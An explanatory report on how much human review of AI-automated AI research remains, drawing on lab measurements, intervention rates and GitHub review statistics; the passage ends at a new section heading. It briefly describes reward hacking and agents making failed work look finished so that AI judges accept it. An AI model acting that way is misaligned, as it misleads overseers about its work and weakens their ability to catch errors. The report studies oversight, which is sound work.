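# How Much Human Review Will Remain in Automated AI Research

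## What counts as human review of AI research?

Human review of AI research means people checking the work of AI systems that help build better AI systems. The practice is new because people only recently began sharing this work with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the work changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology firm. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster.) Agents now also run code and hand off hours of work to other agents.

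OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the report, people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. So checking is a growing part of the human job, and how much of that checking will remain is an open question.

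Review means that a person examines a piece of AI work, or an action an AI proposes, and has the power to change or stop it. Reading a log a week later, with no way to undo anything, doesn't count. Neither does a check by an AI reviewer, meaning an AI system that inspects the work of people or other AIs, however good it is. Scholars disagree about what else oversight should include, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that they agree that spotting and correcting mistakes is a crucial part of it. Review is easily confused with intervention, which is a correction or takeover while the agent is still working, and with sign-off, which is a recorded approval required before a step may go ahead. A person can sign off without having examined anything.

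### One idea, six phases

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed public list of what AI researchers do. It sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. OpenAI uses the same six categories for its own data.

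Suppose someone at a lab suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it trained on easy problems first. In the *decide* phase, somebody has to judge whether this idea deserves time and computing power ahead of fifty others. An agent may have proposed the idea or ranked the list, and a person can ask why this one ranked first.

*Design* turns the hunch into a specification of the model size, the problems and the comparison to be made. Checking the design takes little effort and can catch mistakes that no code test will find. For example, if the easy problems are also better written, flawless code will still give the wrong answer about ordering.

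In the *build* phase, an agent writes the code and prepares the dataset. It submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase, which a person can read before it is merged. While the agent works, a person can also approve or refuse individual actions, such as deleting a directory or opening a network connection.

The next stage is to *run* the experiment, which Epoch AI says includes watching runs in progress, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping finished models available to users. Watching a large run is harder than it sounds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying on rules of thumb and adjustments on the fly. A person can watch the run themselves, or leave it to an agent and wait for an alert.

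*Analysing* the result means working out whether the model really improved. If an agent draws the graphs and writes the conclusion, a researcher can check the raw results or just read the conclusion. *Communicating* the result means writing the memo that other people will act on. A colleague who knows the experiment can challenge the memo before it circulates.

After that the idea goes back to *decide*, with more money at stake. The lab decides whether to repeat the test on a bigger model, or whether to include the change in the core training run, which produces the company's next main model. An idea that keeps succeeding goes through this loop several times, and the last decision is the hardest to reverse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a flaw in a trained model is expensive to fix, because the model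 has to be trained again, and may be impossible to detect.

### Four layers of review

Sorting review by what the reviewer examines is more useful than sorting it by phase, though the phases describe the work itself well. The "Decide" phase, for example, covers both a small follow-up experiment and a training run that occupies a cluster for months, and reviewers would check those two differently.

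| Layer | What a person examines | What a missed mistake tends to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and code | One agent action, or one pull request | A bug, a lost file, a security hole |
| Experiments and analysis | A design, a set of results, a conclusion | A false belief that later work builds on |
| Directions and computing power | Research priorities, and each team's share of the cluster | Months of effort on the wrong problem |
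| Training runs and releases | A proposal to start a large run, to use a model internally, or to release it | A flawed or dangerous model in use |

Items lower in the table are rarer and more consequential. A large lab merges a great many code changes for every model it releases. A committee can spend days reviewing a release, which would be impractical for each pull request. That difference is reason enough to expect review to develop differently in each layer.

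Errors in one layer can affect review in another. A bug in the code of a safety test is a mistake in a pull request, but it can reach the people deciding on a release as a reassuring number. However carefully they read that number, they have no chance of finding the bug. *Autonomous Research Agents (2026)*, a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that oversight catches an agent's errors only when the person is looking at the right level of the work, trusts the agent to the right degree, and has to meet a recorded standard for telling good work from bad. When those conditions aren't met, handing the work to a person can make an unchecked result look human-verified.

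### Shrinking, nominal, persistent

Human review varies in coverage, the share of AI outputs or decisions that a person examines, and in depth, the time and understanding that the person brings to each one. Companies can easily report coverage, but it means little on its own because, as Chan and colleagues note, one company's "human review" may be a quick glance and another's a detailed audit.

What ties the two to results is the catch rate, the share of mistakes in the examined items that reviewers find. A lab can measure it with seeded errors, known mistakes that it plants among real items. If reviewers choose what to read without regard to risk, then

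share of all mistakes caught = coverage × catch rate.

A team that reads 90% of changes and finds 10% of the mistakes in them catches 9% of all mistakes. So does a team that reads 10% of changes and finds 90% of the mistakes in those. The two teams need different remedies, however. More reviewers would help the second team, which reads carefully but covers few changes, but would do very little for the first, which already skims nearly everything.

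That gives three outcomes which measurement can tell apart:

- Review *shrinks* when coverage falls.
- Review becomes *nominal* when coverage stays high but depth and catch rate collapse.
- Review *persists* when people still change outcomes at a steady rate, by rejecting work, redirecting it or stopping it.

A test of whether human review persists should compare rejections with the number of mistakes there were to find. If agents make half as many mistakes as last year, attentive reviewers will reject roughly half as much, and the drop could be mistaken for a decline in review. Seeded errors allow the comparison because their number is known.

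Falling coverage can mislead too. Under review by exception, people see only the cases that an automatic check flags. If a good check flags 5% of the items, those may contain most of the mistakes, and the multiplication above will then understate how many the reviewers catch. Human review has still shrunk, and the safety of the items people don't see depends on the check.

Nominal review is the hardest of the three outcomes to detect, because the ordinary records look healthy. Bodkin and colleagues give a partial example from more than 2,000 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other large organisations. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, the share that received a human review stayed near 80%. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 rate. This suggests that coverage held steady while depth fell, but it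 doesn't establish that the reviews had become nominal, because comments are only a rough measure of attention and the study didn't measure a catch rate. Regular contributors were also submitting far more code (a median increase of 183%), so the same reviewing effort had to cover many more lines.

The usual explanation for why review becomes nominal is that there is too much to review. *Flow-by-Flow (2026)* argues that this happens once the material persistently exceeds the capacity to review it, provided that reviewers answer for the errors, their capacity grows slowly, and an open population of submitters can easily increase its output. The last condition fits scientific conferences better than an AI lab, because a lab owns its agents and can cap what they submit. A lab's review backlog is therefore partly a choice. The paper also uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person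 in the loop who takes the blame without having had meaningful control.

Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension "meaningless", which seems a bit too strong. A manager who can't follow the code can still refuse a training run because it costs too much, or notice that a result is suspiciously good. But that manager's approval is surely meaningless as a check for mistakes buried inside the work.

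A single company can have all three outcomes at once. Imagine a lab where agents submit 10,000 code changes in a month. People carefully read 1,500 of them, whereas a year earlier they read nearly all changes, so code review has shrunk. The agents also write 200 experiment reports, and a researcher signs off on each one after a median of two minutes. When the lab plants mistakes in 20 of those reports, the researchers find only one, so review of experiments is nominal. Review of large training runs persists, because a committee considers four proposals, rejects one and cuts the budget of another, much as it did the year before.

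Across the whole lab, people examined 1,704 of 10,204 items, or 17%. Nearly all the items are code, so this figure mostly reflects how much code people reviewed. It also doesn't show that the committee, though it does review the research, relies on reports that nobody has properly read.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues approach the question of how much review a lab ought to have through the wider idea of oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They distinguish three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is how much actually takes place. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight.

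Review capacity matters only to the extent that it is used, and a company may have the people and tools to check its research but skip the checking out of negligence or to save money. Chan and colleagues do not set an absolute level of demand for review, because people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for safety. Instead, they examine what would raise or lower that demand.

Automation can reduce demand for review if agents become less error-prone than people, but it can also increase it. Agents may make more mistakes than people do because they lack ability, because someone has tampered with their training data, or because of reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. Agents also produce more work per day. And if progress speeds up, each decision matters more, since the next model may be a bigger jump than the last. These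 effects combine, so if agents triple the number of code changes and halve the error rate, there are still one and a half times as many mistakes to find.

The capacity for human review could also rise or fall. Agents take over routine coding, which frees researchers to check work. They leave logs and written reasoning that a human colleague would not, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which human staff would be unlikely to accept. Automated research could also produce better oversight tools. But results may rest on mathematics that nobody on the staff understands, and the company may employ fewer researchers. Those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code that lets a person sense that something is wrong.

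Achieved oversight depends heavily on how people use the time that automation frees. They might spend it on review or, as Chan and colleagues concede, might equally spend it on making models more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight again. A researcher under time pressure may also give an agent its instructions and never look at what it does.

How much AI research people review is a separate question from whether oversight is sufficient. Several of the mechanisms that could improve oversight work through machines. Better monitoring tools, for example, can increase oversight without people examining more items. The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved could therefore close while human review shrinks. It could also widen while human review holds steady, if the need for oversight grows faster than the oversight achieved.

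### Epoch AI's automation scale

To judge how much human review will remain, we also need to measure how much of the work agents do. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5.

| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1, Marginal | Helps now and then with look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
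| 2, Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves the output |
| 5, Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The easy-problems-first idea illustrates the difference between "collaborates" and "leads". When the AI collaborates, a researcher asks an agent to write the code that sorts the problems, looks at the code, asks for a small test run, looks at the results, and decides what to try next. When the AI leads, the researcher asks the agent to find out whether the ordering helps, comes back in the afternoon to a finished report, requests one more comparison, and approves the report. Anthropic puts 26% of its AI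 research and development at the "leads" level (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

The scale combines the AI's share of the work with the person's role in it. Its definition of "leads" includes human approval but sets no standard for that approval. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can supervise and approve in this sense without understanding the output. If the approvals on a task have become nominal, the task is autonomous in practice, but a rater judging by the formal procedure would still score it a 4.

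Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. Two raters could easily disagree about whether a researcher's direction was "close". A company-wide percentage also depends on how the rater weighs a ten-minute task against a two-week one.

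## How much AI research do agents do, and where do people step in?

Most published statistics on agents in AI research come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which measured their own operations in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, also examined Anthropic from outside. All of these measurements have weaknesses, some of which matter more for judging human review than for judging speed.

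### The volume of agent work

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, OpenAI reported in September. In November, it reported an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

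Agents' runtime is a poor measure of their research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* restates the August figure as 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, including agents started by other agents and agents running in parallel. An agent that spends eight hours retrying a broken job adds eight hours to that total without advancing the research. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

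Runtime does, however, limit how closely people can watch agents work. At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, someone who did nothing but watch agents would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour that an agent worked, compared with about 19 minutes in mid-August. Researchers therefore can't be following most agents step by step. These figures don't estimate how much people check, because reading a finished result is much quicker than watching an agent produce it. Heavy users have even less time per agent. In August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400.

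In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Some of the code also does work that would not otherwise have been done. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years.

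An eightfold rise is hard to explain by faster coding alone. An analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, and the discussion of it point to a limit on how much faster coding can raise output. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each line still needed as much of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. For an eightfold rise, either the other work took up no more than an eighth of their time, or it has also sped up, or each line now gets less of it. That work includes reading and checking code. Kwa offers the modelling assumptions as a personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

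Anthropic's automation index tries to measure who was in charge of the work, which hours and lines of code don't show. By that index, Claude "led" 26% of research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic published the index on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and where computing power goes. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and such an agreement would need shared measurements.

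The index weights tasks by human working time, and some of its ratings come from Claude. Weighting by time is reasonable for measuring labour, but it gives too little weight to quick decisions with large consequences. Choosing between two model designs might take an afternoon and commit a computing cluster for months, yet it would count for less than a week of debugging. The index could therefore rise a lot while people still made almost all the large decisions. The steepness of the rise may also be misleading, because "leads" is a threshold. If many tasks were just below it in February, a moderate improvement would move them all above it at once.

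The Rundown AI describes an Anthropic example in which Claude diagnoses a broken pipeline, fixes it and checks the fix. An engineer then only has to decide whether to deploy it. The example would meet the definition of "leads" whether the engineer reviewed the fix carefully or approved it quickly.

### Which tasks agents finish alone

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to go through researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to hand over, as The Rundown AI notes.

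These averages cover many kinds of work, and OpenAI describes its agents' performance as uneven. Monitoring runs was among the uses that grew most notably between January and August 2026. This matters for oversight because a researcher watching a run may notice something odd that nobody thought to set an alert for, and handing the monitoring to an agent can remove that chance.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate on tasks that seem harder. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally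 take two to three days.

The 76% and 46% figures do not show that Claude is the better researcher, because the companies sort tasks differently, use different judges and draw on different staff. A test with a fixed goal gives clearer evidence of progress. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The score is based on running time, so it does not depend on an AI judge. But a task with such a clear goal is unrepresentative of AI research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, models are still weaker at work that calls for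 judgement.

### Where people step in

People still step in often on long tasks. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report. If all the tasks with interventions would have failed without help, people more than doubled the number of long tasks that succeeded. The true effect is probably smaller, since researchers sometimes interrupt an agent only because they have changed their minds.

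High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning. Planning would be a tiny share of the text even if agents made half the plans, because telling someone to stop a run and try a smaller model takes a dozen words, and the code that follows may take thousands of lines.

The interviews in the November report are better evidence, though they rely on memory and on what people like to believe about their own contribution. Staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and criticised agents' research judgement. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

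An Anthropic project from April 2026 shows how little people can need to do when a research problem has a clear score. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by the share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

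People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. They were also needed afterwards, in a sense, because the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A reviewer who looked only at the 97% score would have missed this.

The largest study of how people and agents divide decisions covers ordinary users rather than AI researchers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

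A typical session had about four turns. An instruction led to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to more than a hundred. In sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, the average was about 16 actions per instruction.

These percentages probably overstate the human share of all agent work. The study left out non-interactive use, in which agents run without a person in the conversation, and Anthropic says this is a substantial part of all activity. The classifier also counts decisions equally, regardless of importance.

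In the same study, users whom Claude rated as experts at their task got about 12 actions from each instruction, while novices got about five. Among sessions that ran into errors, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success with hard evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. So giving an agent more freedom can go along with better supervision. But the expertise rating depends partly on whether users correct Claude and what they ask it to verify, so the study partly defines expertise as being good at checking.

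Colleagues also seem to step into one another's work less. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee called each small favour that people now ask of Claude instead of a colleague, such as getting a script to run, "a lost bid for human collaboration". A colleague who helps to fix an experiment also sees how it works and may ask why it is set up that way, though nobody would have recorded the conversation as review.

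### How much faster the research goes

None of these figures show whether better models arrive sooner. METR tried to find out in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evaluators worked for eleven weeks with data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

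The evaluators' central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. That is a fair summary, but it leaves out that the estimate covers only well-defined tasks, where agents do best.

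A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in each researcher's work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally,

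rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If labour and computing power matter equally, making algorithms improve g times as fast with the same computing power takes g² times the labour, so improving them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The estimate is very sensitive to the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

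Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate but only weak support for it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was 4 times, and Anthropic itself thought this too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

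Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a world in which researchers do everything ten times faster, including reading and thinking. Real researchers do not read ten times faster, so if the uplift is near ten, either agents do most of the checking as well, or people examine a much smaller part of the work than they used to.

METR's assessment could have settled some of this, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

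METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't tell why human checking has not held the company back. People may be checking efficiently, agents may be doing most of the checking, or some of it may not be happening.

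METR's access was still valuable because it exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report put the central estimate just under two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public wording was arguably accurate, but most readers would have imagined a much lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

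### Why falling intervention rates are ambiguous

Anthropic's staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the most complex tasks. Anthropic treats this as evidence that Claude writes code that works. That may well be right, but an intervention usually requires both a mistake and a person who notices it:

interventions = tasks with a mistake × share of those mistakes that someone notices.

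Suppose researchers give an agent 100 tasks and intervene in 30 of them, and a year later they intervene in 15. This drop could have happened in at least three ways.

| Situation | Tasks with a mistake | Share noticed | Interventions | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 |
| Later, with better agents | 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 |
| Later, with easier tasks | 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 |
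| Later, with less attention | 40 | 37.5% | 15 | 25 |

In the easier-tasks row, mistakes fall without the agent improving. If it makes mistakes in 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, reducing the hard tasks from 75 to 25 out of 100 cuts the mistakes from 40 to 20. The less-attention row is the dangerous one, because the intervention rate looks just as good while missed mistakes rise from 10 to 25.

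Better agents surely explain part of the real decline. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, all participants had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models and allowed them eight hours of active work. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match the older model's eight-hour result. Easier work can't explain the difference, since the task was fixed. Unnoticed failures probably can't either, because a slow script is hard to overlook.

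Easier tasks seem to be a weaker explanation, because OpenAI's researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level work over time, and Anthropic's decline extends to its hardest category. But people still choose which hard problems to give to an agent, and they may have learned to keep the unsuitable ones for themselves. They may also write better instructions, or let an agent finish before sending the work back, which moves the human check from the middle of the task to the end.

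It is harder to confirm or rule out that people are paying less attention, because they don't intervene when they miss a mistake. They probably do pay somewhat less attention to each task as agents work more hours. Planting errors on purpose and checking how many people catch would help distinguish between the explanations.

### When an AI grades the work

Overlooked bugs can also inflate the success rates. An AI judge at Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, and a user who misses a bug doesn't correct it. If users became less attentive, the intervention rate would fall and the success rate would rise, and the two trends would seem to confirm each other.

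The judge also makes mistakes. If agents succeed at 60% of tasks, and the judge accepts 95% of the good work and 40% of the bad, the reported success rate is 73%. If agents then become better at making failed work look finished, so that the judge accepts 60% of the bad work, the reported rate rises to 81% even though agents still succeed at only 60% of tasks. A judge from the same family of models as the agent may be especially prone to accepting bad work, since it could find the same wrong answers plausible.

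OpenAI reduces the problem by scoring only tasks whose true outcome it can find. This makes the scores more trustworthy but less representative. The figures will tend to leave out research whose value takes months to become clear, where human judgement probably matters most.

Reported success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. In the Claude Code study, users with at least intermediate expertise reached partial success or better in 91–92% of sessions. The figure was 28–33% when Anthropic required full success and at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or committed code. The company also compared its classifiers' labels with automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. This comparison helps check whether the classifiers identified the kind of work correctly, but not whether the code was correct.

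Even work that looks ready to publish can turn out to be wrong on a closer reading. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company revised fourteen of the manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

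## What has happened to the review of AI-written code?

Code review leaves a better public record than any other human check on AI research. Companies seldom publish who read an experiment report or who argued against a training run. But many AI developers keep some of their code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, which saves every proposed change with its reviewers' names and comments. The code behind the largest models mostly stays private, so these records are better evidence about AI software in general than about research inside the leading labs.

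### How pull request review works

A project on GitHub has a main branch, the version of the code that everyone shares. To change it, a developer works on a separate copy, saves the work in small bundles called commits, and opens a pull request when the change is ready. Other people can then read the altered lines, comment on them, ask for revisions, and approve or reject the change. After approval, someone merges the change into the main branch. From time to time, the project's developers package that branch into a numbered release for users.

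Some coding agents work beside the developer, who can watch the edits and stop them. Others take a task, work alone on a remote machine and open the pull request themselves, so the reviewer may be the first person to see the code.

Automatic tests usually run before anyone reads a change. They catch code that crashes or gives an answer already known to be wrong. Human reviewers are most useful for catching mistakes nobody thought to test for. Suppose an agent writes code to sort mathematics problems from easy to hard, and the code silently drops every problem without a difficulty rating. The tests pass, and the model trains on a smaller dataset than anyone intended. A reviewer who understands the purpose of the change might ask what happens to the unrated problems.

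Mistakes of this sort may make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on statistical work in economics. The agent removed almost all the loud failures, where a script doesn't run or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, where it runs and returns a wrong value. If a chatbot's scripts had 20 failures of each kind, the agent's might have one loud failure and ten silent ones. That is far fewer failures, but ten of the remaining eleven would take careful reading to find.

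Review also spreads knowledge of the code. Bodkin and colleagues describe it as the traditional way for developers to understand what others have written, and cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. They also cite a 2014 study of three large software projects, which found that participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release. (Careful teams may simply be better at both.)

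### How many changes people still review

Bodkin and colleagues have produced the most detailed measurement so far. They studied 224 organisations (179 AI developers and 45 larger organisations with some AI projects) and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks.

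| Merged changes | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per line, June 2026 (early 2024 rate without AI = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 46% |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | 36% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 20% |

Review coverage stayed near 80% for ordinary changes and was lower for changes with detected AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the study weights each repository (a project's store of code) by its number of core contributors instead of its number of changes. With that weighting, the two rates in June were 78.1% and 78.2%, so the gap alone doesn't show that people approve AI-written code without reviewing it.

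A made-up case shows how this can happen. One project reviews 90% of all its changes, and another reviews 50%. The first has 1,000 ordinary changes and 100 AI-assisted ones, and the second has 200 of each. The pooled review rate is 83% for ordinary changes and 63% for AI-assisted ones, although each project reviews both kinds at the same rate. Similarly, a few busy repositories with a lot of AI use and relatively little review seem to pull the pooled figure down here.

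Bodkin and colleagues count 42 high-volume accounts, which they call "fleet operators", that each merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter. They define the group by volume alone, so some of this code may come from older kinds of automation rather than AI. These accounts supplied 4.7% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half to a fifth. Part of that drop comes from repositories that were new or had been less active. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' changes in June.

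The study doesn't state overall figures, but adding its three groups together shows that people reviewed 76% of all merged changes in early 2024 and 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, the figure is 77% in both periods. In the 332 steadily active repositories, it rose from 76% to 78%, even with those accounts included. So established projects haven't stopped reviewing changes. The decline is concentrated in a few dozen high-volume accounts, which by 2026 produced more than a third of all the changes that no one reviewed.

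Undetected AI use weakens every comparison between AI-assisted and other code. The researchers detected AI use from traces such as an agent's signature in a commit, an agent's own account, or a telltale name for the working copy. They found such traces in 17% of changes by the end, but some tools leave none by default, and some ways of merging erase them. The group "without detected AI use" therefore surely contains plenty of AI-written code. If people treat AI-written code differently, the study will understate the difference.

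### More code or less attention?

The fall in comments per line looks alarming, but the 183% rise in code per regular contributor could explain it without any loss of diligence. If reviewers wrote exactly as many comments as before and spread them over that much more code, comments per line would fall to

1 ÷ 2.83 ≈ 35%

of the earlier rate. The observed figures are 36% for changes with detected AI use and 46% for the rest. On this reading, reviewers are working as hard as they ever did, perhaps a little harder, and there is simply too much code.

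It would be easy to make too much of how well these numbers match.

The 183% increase describes what a few hundred regular authors submitted, while the comment rates cover every merged and reviewed change outside the high-volume accounts, including those from thousands of occasional contributors. The increase is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 3.6 times, which would put the expected comment rate between 27% and 48%. It also measures how much people write rather than how much each reviewer has to read, which is what matters here.

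The study's monthly counts of changes, lines and comments allow a more direct check.

| Average per reviewed change | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI use | June 2026, detected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Reviewers used to leave an average of 1.45 comments on each change and now leave about a quarter fewer. Changes have also become much longer, which accounts for most of the fall in comments per line. The drop in comments per change accounts for the rest. In June, AI-assisted changes got as many comments each as other changes, so their greater length accounts for the whole difference in comments per line between the two.

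It is harder to say whether the missing comments matter. The line counts include generated files and code copied from elsewhere, which nobody would read closely anyway. An AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems, or the author may have fixed them with an agent before opening the pull request. But a comment pasted from a chatbot counts as human if it comes from a person's account. Only 20% to 26% of changes outside the high-volume accounts had any human comment on a specific line. When reviewers left no such comment, the data don't show whether they read every line and found nothing wrong or just clicked "approve".

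The same calculation gives a worse result inside a lab. Anthropic's typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so if engineers spent the same time reviewing, each line would get an eighth as much review time. Engineers who no longer type code can spend more time reading it, but even if reviewing went from 20% to 80% of their week, each line would get only half as much time as before.

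### Why more code has not meant many more releases

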